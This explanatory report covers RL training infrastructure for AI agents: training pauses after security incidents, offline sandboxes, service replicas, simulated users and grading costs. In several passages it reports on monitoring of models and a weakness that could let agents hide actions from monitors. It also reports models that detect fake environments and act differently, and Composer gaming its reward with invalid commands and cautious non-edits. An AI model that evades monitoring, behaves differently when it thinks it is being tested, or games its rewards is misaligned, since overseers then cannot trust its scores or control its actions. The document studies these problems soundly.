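On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to check how the models behaved. One reason was the Hugging Face incident. Another was early evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks.

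The disruption went beyond the two weeks. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research if they could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. Staff then had to check each project before it could resume, and many that used Astra were still waiting in mid-August. OpenAI says meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

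Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI paused again, stopping training and evaluation for most of its capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

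OpenAI later said that the September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It wants industry-wide standards so that a company that takes longer over security doesn't fall behind. Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model from November to January is a different case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was to allow more work on security and alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it.

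Some of the new costs continue after training resumes. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in RL training or evaluation. The first stage checks the model's internal activity at every token, and more expensive systems investigate anything suspicious. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

Digital agents are now monitored, which serves a similar purpose to having an operator stand beside a robot. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, though this varies a lot between projects. At 20%, monitoring would add $1.50 to the $7.50 per attempt implied by Erdil and colleagues' assumptions. That is nearly twice the 80 cents of operator time in the earlier estimate for a robot attempt, although a digital attempt usually covers a much longer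 piece of work.

### Practising offline

Since October, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, calls the replacement an "offline world". Agents can still browse, search and use applications, but with stored copies of web pages. Anthropic began restricting live access for its newer models two weeks earlier, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

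Disconnecting a training system from the internet is difficult. InfoCom cites a security engineer at OpenAI who explained that training uses many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that fully separating data centres from the internet would practically require moving research teams into them. He doubted that the added security would justify the burden for a company acting alone.

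OpenAI's solution doesn't go that far. After July, it kept some connections for services such as logging and authentication. It then used teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found weaknesses in almost all of those services, Business Standard reports. The company fixed the weaknesses and has reserved a large amount of computing for more of these attacks, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). That computing can't be used for training.

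Outside checks are still limited. Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI systems, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

Developers can also allow a few connections instead of none. In DeepSeek's system, each task has a list of permitted services, so an agent might be able to download Python packages but not JavaScript ones. Huang and colleagues can change the list as a task moves from one stage to the next. Cursor sends all internet traffic from its sandboxes through a service that enforces rules about what agents may request. Both arrangements keep practice closer to real programming work than a complete block would,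 but developers have to defend every connection they permit.

### Frequent small failures and rare large ones

The two kinds of damage spread differently. Suppose each of 96 robots has a 1% chance of breaking down on any day and takes a day to repair. On average, about one robot is under repair while the others keep practising. Now suppose 100,000 sandboxes share a flaw that has a 1% chance each day of forcing the developer to stop all training for a day. The average loss is also 1% of attempts, but every sandbox loses the same days.

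Exact copying causes this concentration, because a flaw in one sandbox is usually present in every other sandbox of the same design, and every copy of a model may be able to exploit it. Robots can also fail together, for instance if a fleet receives a bad policy update, but each robot can damage only what it can reach.

OpenAI's two pauses lost many attempts. At the rate of one DeepSeek unit, eleven days would be 33 million sandboxes, about as many attempts as 96 robots would make in a year at 94 seconds each. But the pauses add up to only 25 days, or about 7% of a year, and the first stopped only part of OpenAI's training. Digital agents would keep most of their lead in speed even if such pauses happened every year.

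That comparison includes only the developer's losses. Hugging Face and the other organisations had to deal with intrusions they hadn't agreed to, and their costs aren't included in anyone's price per attempt. A worse incident could also lead to a much longer stop.

How far the damage can spread depends mainly on what the agent can reach.

| Kind of practice | What a failed attempt can damage |
|---|---|
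| Maths problems answered in text, without tools | Nothing beyond the score |
| Programming or browsing stored web pages in an offline sandbox | The sandbox, and sometimes others on the same machine |
| Programming with a few permitted connections | The same, plus any service those connections reach |
| Live websites and accounts, or security tests with internet access | Other people's systems, data and money |
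| Physical work | The robot, nearby objects and people within reach |

Narayanan's shopping agent belongs in the fourth row because its mistakes cost real money. Most maths and much ordinary programming practice can stay in the first two rows. But the second row applies only if the environment is actually isolated, and the September incident began in one that OpenAI believed was offline. Stronger models also need stronger isolation, which is why OpenAI applies its strictest rules to Astra and to models built for security work.

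OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It plans to restore broader access once its safeguards justify it, but hasn't said what improvements it would require. Until then, some tests will be hard to move offline, including those like the AI Security Institute's, where internet access helped make the test realistic.

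## Outside services and other people

A snapshot covers only what is inside the sandbox. Restoring one can't unsend an email, take back a payment or reverse a change to a record on another firm's server, so Huang and colleagues, who built BunshinRL, note that outside services need separate handling.

*Outside state* is anything outside the sandbox that a task changes or depends on, such as live websites, other firms' services and other people. Developers can keep an agent away from it, try to undo the agent's changes, or build a *replica*, an imitation of the service or person for the agent to practise on.

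### A tax return, step by step

Most steps in Patel's test case, a small business's tax return, depend on outside state. In the table, a step is *restorable* if a snapshot can undo it, and *imitable* if a snapshot can't undo it but a developer could build a useful replica of it. The waiting times are rough assumptions.

| Step | Kind | Wait in real life |
|---|---|---|
| Read the receipts and last year's return on disk | Restorable | Seconds |
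| Search the owner's email | Imitable, with a copied or invented mailbox | Seconds |
| Log in to the bank and download statements | Imitable, with invented accounts | Minutes, or hours if the owner has to approve the login |
| Ask suppliers for missing invoices | Imitable in part, with a language model as the supplier | Days |
| Ask the owner which costs were for business | Imitable in part, with a language model as the owner | Hours to a day |
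| Enter the figures in online accounting software | Imitable | Seconds |
| Calculate the tax | Restorable | Seconds |
| File the return and pay | Imitable | Seconds, but only once a year |
| Find out whether the tax office questions the return | Neither, since outsiders don't know how it decides | Months or years |

The agent's own work might take 20 minutes, but waiting for replies takes days. Because the agent needs every invoice, it has to wait for the slowest supplier even if it writes to all of them at once. If each of ten suppliers independently has an 80% chance of replying within three days, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

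Real suppliers also make it hard to repeat the task. A GRPO group of eight attempts would send each supplier eight requests for one invoice, and the later replies would depend on the earlier ones. A developer could use eight different firms, but then the firms would cause part of the difference in scores. Robotics labs have the same problem when a person rebuilds the scene between attempts.

Replicas remove nearly all the waiting. A simulated supplier can answer in seconds, or the developer can move the sandbox's clock forward three days.

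### Practising on live services

Agents can practise directly on some outside services, as long as they mostly read and search. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft trained a family of small web agents, mainly on attempts made on live websites. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, made the attempts, and the small agents learned to imitate those that passed three automatic checks. An earlier version of this process cost about $1 per task.

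Live websites limited what the agents could learn. Many tasks need a login, and Awadallah and colleagues consider it dangerous to let a half-trained agent log in unsupervised. Other tasks, such as booking a hotel room for a specific date, expire once the date passes. Before testing their agents on one benchmark, the researchers had to correct old dates and unclear wording in 270 of its tasks.

Some websites also block automated visitors. *Weblica* (2026) reports that timeouts and bot detection made training unstable in WebGym, an earlier system that used live sites. An agent can't learn anything useful from a failure if the website would have blocked it no matter what it did. Awadallah and colleagues ran their tests through a browser-hosting service that reduces blocking, then repeated the blocked tasks without the service.

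Many services limit how many requests a customer can make. If a service accepts 60 requests a minute and each attempt makes six a minute, only ten attempts can run at once, even if the developer has 100,000 sandboxes.

Some actions are unsafe to repeat. If the connection drops just after an agent presses "pay", the agent may not know whether the payment went through, and it could pay twice if it tries again. Some payment services let the customer's software attach a unique label to each payment and ignore a second request with the same label. An agent filling in an ordinary web form often has no such protection.

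Awadallah and colleagues therefore kept their agents away from these actions on live sites. They barred GPT-5.4 from creating accounts or posting on forums. When GPT-5.4 sent its simulated user a question, another model checked whether the answer could lead to a real login, purchase or message. If it could, the software ended and discarded the attempt. This protected the websites, but it also meant that no training example could show an agent buying a plane ticket, only searching for a flight.

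### Undoing changes on another server

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, give the example of an agent that corrects a remote database and writes a local report on its changes. If a developer restores only the sandbox, the report disappears but the corrections remain. Their system, Planarian, tries to reverse both, even if the remote service has no undo function.

The agent sends its requests through a *proxy*, a program that sits between it and the outside service. For each request that would change a database, the proxy does the following:

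1. It checks whether it can make the request reversible, and refuses the request if it can't.
2. It saves the current contents of the rows that the request will change.
3. It carries out the request.
4. It notes which rows the request affected, including any new ones.
5. It adds the steps needed to undo the request to a log.

The database treats steps 2 to 4 as a single transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do. A snapshot consists of the sandbox's files and running programs, and a position in the log. To return to a snapshot, Planarian undoes every later request, starting with the most recent, and then restores the sandbox. For example, if the agent changed an invoice from £100 to £120 and then to £150, undoing the changes in this order returns it to £120 and then to £100. Undoing them in the opposite order would leave it at £120.

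Planarian restores the state without rewinding the agent's own record of the task. It adds a note describing the restored state and what happened in earlier tries, so the agent can avoid repeating a mistake.

Guo and colleagues built the remote part only for SQL, the standard language for working with databases. They recorded an agent's requests on 50 database tasks, then replayed them with and without Planarian, saving the state after each request. The whole process took 3% longer with Planarian. Because the test replayed recorded requests, it measured how much time the protection added but not whether it helps an agent do better work.

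The most striking result, a score 15 times as high, comes from the video game Mario and involves no outside business service. In the other two games tested, the score was 1.4 times as high. Some of this gain may be a side effect, because taking snapshots without restoring them also raised the scores, possibly by changing the games' timing.

The method has several limits:

- Developers have to write undo rules for each kind of service. A sent email or a bank transfer has no dependable undo, so a proxy of this kind would have to refuse it.
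- Planarian assumes that nobody else is using the same records. If a bookkeeper corrects an invoice after the agent has changed it, going back could erase the correction. If the accounting software has already sent a customer a reminder because of the agent's change, the customer still has the reminder.
- It can't fork a remote service unless the service supports separate branches, as the databases Neon and Dolt do. Otherwise, Planarian cuts the forked sandbox off from the service. This is a serious limit for training with GRPO.

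Other systems hold an action back until the agent or its user confirms it. This suits the last step of a task, such as filing the return, but not a request for an invoice, because the supplier can't answer an email that hasn't been sent.

In the tax example, Planarian could protect the bookkeeping if the firm kept its accounts in an SQL database that only the agent used. The supplier emails, the payment and the filing would still be irreversible.

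### Copied websites and business software

Awadallah and colleagues built six replica sites to teach their agents what they couldn't learn on live ones. The replicas cover email, calendars, media streaming, online marketplaces, appointment scheduling and the management of machine-learning experiments. People first recorded themselves using the original service. A coding agent then used the recordings to write a working copy with its own database, which it filled with invented data, such as the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm. The early versions had buttons that did nothing and missing cases, which typically took three to five rounds of human review to fix.

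An agent can send any email or buy anything in these replicas, because the software resets the database between attempts. But a replica contains only the behaviour that its builders saw or thought of. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a coding agent that builds copies from screenshots, and the paper acknowledges that these aren't identical to the originals. For instance, a screenshot of a bank's payment page doesn't show which payments will make the bank phone the customer.

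Replicas are also tidier than the web. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays to its imitation websites. *TimeWarp* (2026) builds several versions of each site because real sites change and most replicas don't. Robotics developers similarly vary the friction in a simulator, but they know that friction matters. It is harder to prepare an agent for a rule that the replica's developers haven't come across.

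The evidence that skills carry over is encouraging but incomplete. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), one agent practised on generated websites that nobody had checked, while another practised on verified ones and received more detailed feedback. On three outside benchmarks, the second agent's success rate was 6.2 percentage points higher on WebArena-style tasks, 14.2 on WebShop and 16.5 on MiniWoB++. The gains were largest where the test sites resembled the practice sites. All three benchmarks are also imitations, so the experiment did not test whether skills carry over to real websites.

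Awadallah and colleagues tested their agents on live sites, including with Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. Their 9-billion-parameter model completed 63.4% of these tasks, averaged over three runs, compared with 34.1% for its predecessor. They think the replicas contributed to this gain. But attempts in replicas made up only 12.8% of the training data, and the researchers had also changed the teacher model, the automatic checks and the way they generated tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the replicas helped.

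The live tests also avoided the actions that agents were meant to learn from the replicas. No real user was available to approve a purchase, so whenever the agent asked a question, the software sent an instruction to continue without taking an irreversible step. On the researchers' own benchmark, stopping at that point could count as success.

For software that developers can run themselves, the reality gap can almost disappear. In *CUA-Sandbox*, Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that lets many attempts share one running copy of an application while keeping each attempt's data separate. They trained the same small model in this system and in ordinary Docker containers, then tested both versions in the same standard environment.

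| Test | Before training | Trained in Docker | Trained in CUA-Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 8.25% | 12.93% | 13.05% |
| VisualWebArena | 18.13% | 27.03% | 27.03% |
| OSWorld | 14.96% | 25.48% | 26.04% |

What the model learned in the shared application was just as useful in the standard environment. But when Yan and colleagues ran four existing models in both environments, every model scored higher in CUA-Sandbox, in one case by ten percentage points on OSWorld. Even a faithful set-up can therefore differ from the original in ways that affect results.

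### Simulated customers and colleagues

Developers usually ask a language model to play a supplier or customer, because they can't download a real one as they can a database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared such simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a test in which a customer-service agent handles requests about flights and shop orders. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

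The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with real people. Most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier than real people did, and with the easiest one the agent succeeded 77.8% of the time. The table compares messages that people wrote with messages from GPT-4o, one of these models.

| Share of messages | Real people | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
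| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, while a real customer might say only that she needs help with a return. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. In a small trial on 50 tasks, telling a model how real people had behaved made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

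A developer can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

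The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were also playing roles. They had instructions to return an item or change a flight, so they couldn't simply lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead uses records of real decisions, from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of those conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

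Chen stopped a sample of these conversations at three points and gave a language model everything said so far, along with the customer's profile. The model then wrote the customer's next message. Another model rated both this message and the real one on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The error at each point is:

> D = rating of the simulated message − rating of the real message

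D averaged +0.09 for customers who eventually paid and +0.40 for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for their simulated versions, and weighed up the purchase in 21.9%, compared with 40.1%. Many real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while the simulated ones asked about the price.

Chen then told the model that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. The average error fell to about a fifth, but the model portrayed eventual buyers as too reluctant. The gap between the two groups hardly changed, because the model couldn't identify which customers were really uninterested.

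An agent trained on these simulated customers would be rewarded for pressure that often fails with real ones. In Chen's study, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real customers. The study is a single-author preprint about one company, but a second simulator and a second rating model gave similar results. In the tax example, an agent that practises with suppliers who always reply never learns to chase an invoice. A developer could make some suppliers stay silent at random, but would still have to guess which reminders make a real supplier answer.

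Models trained on real users' messages may imitate users better than assistants playing the part. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants performed substantially worse with such models, which exposed weaknesses that hadn't shown up with more cooperative simulators. But a lower score doesn't prove that the simulated user is realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested four models designed to imitate people, and the agent did worse with all four than with real customers. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions.

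Even checking a simulator is difficult. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but three existing sets of checks failed to detect it.

### When the agent notices the imitation

A replica can also fail because the agent detects it. Federico Cassano, research lead for Cursor's programming model, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. He says it then behaves differently than it does with real users and tries tricks that earn a higher reward, so Cursor makes its practice environments as much like a user's computer as possible. He gives no figures for how often models detect a fake environment.

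RL makes the behaviour likely because it reinforces anything that raises the score. If every invented supplier had an address at the same fictional company, an agent could learn one way of working for that address and another for everyone else. Its practice scores would then be a poor measure of its real work. *WebForge* uses encrypted storage and decoy codes to block shortcuts that wouldn't exist on real websites. Robot policies exploit flaws in simulators too. One trained in a video model learned to put the gripper in front of the cube. That mistake showed up as soon as the real robot tried it, but an agent that behaves differently in practice tasks than in real ones may be harder to catch.

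### Predicting what software will do

Developers who can't copy a service could use a world model to predict its responses. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested how much such predictions help an agent choose its actions during a task. At each step, the agent proposed three actions, and the same language model then acted as a judge and picked one. The researchers also prepared a tutorial for each of 360 everyday desktop tasks.

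In some versions, the researchers gave the judge written predictions of each action's outcome. In others, they gave it screenshots of the actual outcome, which they got by saving the virtual machine's state, trying each action and then restoring the state. No visual world model could predict the next screen more accurately than this, so the result gives a rough upper limit on how much these judges could gain from more accurate predictions. The table shows success rates for one of the three models tested, with two steps of lookahead and up to 50 steps per task.

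| What the judge sees | Without a tutorial | With a tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| Written predictions | 49.4% | 51.5% |
| Real future screenshots | 50.6% | 57.7% |

Giving the agent a tutorial helped far more than showing it the results of actions in advance. Once it had a tutorial, even perfect predictions of those results added almost nothing. In failed attempts, the agent most often misjudged whether the task was complete. The judge also often failed to identify which action would make progress, even when it was shown the result.

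The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The written predictions came from a general model with no special training in making them, and a judge trained to use predictions might benefit more from them. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't train an agent inside a world model, as researchers have done with robots. A world model seems unnecessary for ordinary desktop software, since a developer can fork the machine and see what happens. A world model would be more useful for services that nobody can fork, but the researchers excluded nine tasks that needed Google Drive credentials or that websites had blocked.

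### How the digital gap differs from the robot's

A robot's simulator is always an approximation, because nobody can write down the exact state of a physical object such as a cable. Software has an exact description that its owner can copy, so the obstacle to copying a bank's website or a tax office's filing system is mostly permission. A tax office could remove much of the gap between simulated and real filing by offering a test version that runs the same software but has no legal effect.

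A supplier's accountant has no owner who can give permission to make a copy. The gap between a replica and the real person resembles the gap between simulation and reality for robots, and it may be worse, because people react to the agents they deal with. Friction stays the same however many robots practise against it, but if thousands of firms use agents that send the same polite reminder, suppliers may start to ignore it, and replicas of those suppliers will go out of date. Markets shift too, as in Narayanan's example of companies that all use the same AI.

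The usual remedy is to combine simulated practice with real practice. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. This saves most of the human effort but less of the calendar time. Suppose an agent learning to prepare tax returns needs 100 rounds of 20 minutes with replicas, then five week-long rounds with real suppliers. The replica rounds take about 33 hours, and the real ones take 35 days.

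A robotics lab can check a skill learned in a simulator much faster than a developer can test an agent on real tax returns. At 94 seconds per attempt, 30 real robot trials take 47 minutes. Thirty real tax returns would take at least a week even if they ran side by side, and the developer would need 30 firms willing to take part.

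## Scoring work that has no answer key

A developer with 100,000 sandboxes can run a task 100,000 times in an afternoon, but the model learns nothing from the attempts unless a person or a program scores them. Scoring a short programming exercise costs almost nothing, but scoring a research paper or a business plan can cost more than producing it, or take years.

A score can come from an automatic check, a person's judgement, or an outcome that arrives later, such as whether a drug works. One job may need all three. For a tax return, software checks the sums, the owner says which costs were for business, and the tax office may object years later.

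Whether a task is digital has little to do with how easy it is to score. The model that graded Fang and colleagues' robot arm took 2.6 seconds per verdict, while an expert may need days to judge a research paper, even though the paper is digital.

### What a grader costs to build

Somebody has to write an automatic check before the model's first attempt. For a report published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about this work. They work at AI companies and at the start-ups that sell those companies practice environments. In this field, a task consists of a grader and an instruction to the model, and it runs inside an environment that may hold hundreds of other tasks.

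| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | mostly $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex programming task | up to $20,000, but rarely |

These are insiders' estimates, and the Slack figure comes from a single interviewee. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

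The cost of a task is modest once a developer spreads it over many attempts. Erdil and colleagues assumed 64 attempts per run and five runs, so a $2,000 task adds $6.25 to each attempt, slightly less than the $7.50 they allowed for computing.

Getting the grader right is harder than paying for it. Interviewees most often worried about *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might find the solution online, or look at later versions of the project, where the bug is already fixed. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against such tricks.

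The task also has to be hard enough to teach something but not so hard that every attempt fails. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including at least one success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible or the grader may be broken, so a careful developer has a second person try the task without seeing the solution. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

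All this work takes people, and interviewees said that experts were fairly easy to find but that managing them and checking their work was the main obstacle to growth. For instance, some contractors may have a language model write the tasks for them without saying so. A robotics lab also needs people, but it needs them again for every few attempts, whereas a good digital grader can score millions of attempts once it is built.

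### Code that passes its tests

A grader may check too little even if no model has tricked it. METR (2026) measured how much the tests miss in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, each with tests that a correct fix should pass.

METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of these projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 by human programmers, without knowing which were which. Nearly all the AI patches had passed the tests, and the projects had accepted the human patches years before.

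The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so this kind of judgement is noisy even among experts. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even the adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. They rejected some patches only for being verbose or ignoring the project's style, and others for breaking different parts of the program or not fixing the original problem.

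In RL, such a gap limits what a model can learn. Suppose four of eight attempts pass the tests, but a maintainer would accept only two of those four. Training reinforces all four equally, so it doesn't teach the model to produce solutions like the two acceptable ones over the other two.

METR doesn't claim that models are unable to write acceptable code. The agents had one try each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults.

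Developers can also score qualities that tests don't measure. When Cursor trains Composer 2, it adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The team still has to monitor how these rewards affect the model's behavior. At times the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the command line, and the team occasionally had to add further rewards to correct such habits.

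### Scores from people already using the product

Hiring people to judge work is expensive for a developer, but a product with many users gets judgements from people who are already using it for their own work.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses Tab to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so even a small change in its behaviour soon becomes measurable.

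In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected score for showing a suggestion is:

> 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when p is lower. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

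Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its programming agent, whose work is harder to judge than a single edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that collects billions of tokens of real use, turns users' reactions into scores, and uses those scores to update the model. The team then tests the new version to check that it hasn't become worse, and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so 100 successive updates would take about three weeks.

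In Cursor's comparisons between versions, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error, but they come from real users. The alternative is to simulate users, and Jackson and colleagues say a programmer is much harder to imitate than a programmer's computer.

Live use also gave Composer new ways to exploit the reward. The team had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one when it was likely to fail and thus avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

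Having many users partly makes up for the delay in human feedback. When thousands of people use a product at once, a company doesn't have to wait long for feedback, even if each person takes an hour to react. Robot makers can also learn from robots in use, but few have that many in use. At 94 seconds per attempt, the 96-robot fleet would make about 88,000 attempts a day, while Tab handles 400 million requests a day, although each request is a far smaller piece of work.

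The method works less well for rare jobs. Jackson and colleagues found that the scores are noisy enough to require large batches, which a single biologist sorting cells on her own slides can't supply. Users can also score only what they notice, so an edit with an undiscovered security flaw may stay in the code for years. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour because most of its tasks are still short, but the team expects agents to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. That would make the scores rarer but more informative.

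### New results that a program can check

Some original work is quick to score because checking an answer doesn't always require knowing it in advance. For example, a mathematician can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program can then check the proof, even if nobody has proved the theorem before.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results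 came with a Lean proof.

Writing a proof in Lean used to take people a lot of work, but models can now do it. A version of Astra formalised all ten arguments for OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August. Finding the ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. OpenAI has also claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Its model searched for about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying the answer, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Scoring therefore took about a sixth of the total time.

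Experts still have to check the results that lack a Lean proof. One day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one undermined the other two, and it revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

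Epoch AI points out that a Lean check is reliable only if someone has translated the problem into Lean correctly. If the translation leaves out a condition, the model may prove something much easier. The written paper can also differ from the Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in the Navier–Stokes work. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different route from the paper's.

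That kind of mismatch does little harm in training, because a developer can reward the Lean proof and ignore the paper. A greater limitation is that Lean can't check whether a theorem was worth proving. Buzzard's seven out of 30 is one specialist's informal judgment on that question, and no program could have made it.

Programs can also measure how fast code runs. If an agent rewrites the software that trains a small language model, a developer can run the new version, check that the trained model is as good as before, and use the running time as the score. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had achieved a speed-up of about 52 times on training code. This is a company's claim about its own model, but repeating the measurement doesn't require judging the agent's taste or originality.

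### When only experts can tell

Much research can't be scored with a clock. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two human-written AI papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the findings.

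Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs for experiments and full web access. The agents searched the literature, fixed broken computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Beforehand, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

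The original authors then reviewed both results as they would conference submissions and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on data they had picked or invented. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on its approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

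Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which might have biased them against other approaches. Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, argues that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on a repeat of one task, though newer models may do better. The reviewers' complaints are also specific enough for other experts to check.

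The time needed for grading matters here as much as the verdict. Each review took an expert days, so the researchers could study only two papers. Suppose a developer trained a model this way, with eight attempts per question and two days of an expert's time per paper. Each question would take 16 expert days, and a batch of 100 questions would take 1,600. The attempts are also slow. At six days each, 100 successive rounds would take 600 days, not including grading.

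Hiring less specialised reviewers would be cheaper, but their scores would be noisier. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the variation in review scores was subjective. Averaging three independent reviews would reduce the subjective share from a half to a quarter, but would cost three times as much.

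How much this slows AI research depends on how much of that research is open-ended, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. Agents can already practise a large part of the work if most progress comes from improving measurable things such as training speed, but they have very little to practise on if progress depends on choosing the right question and noticing when an idea has failed.

### Waiting for the experiment

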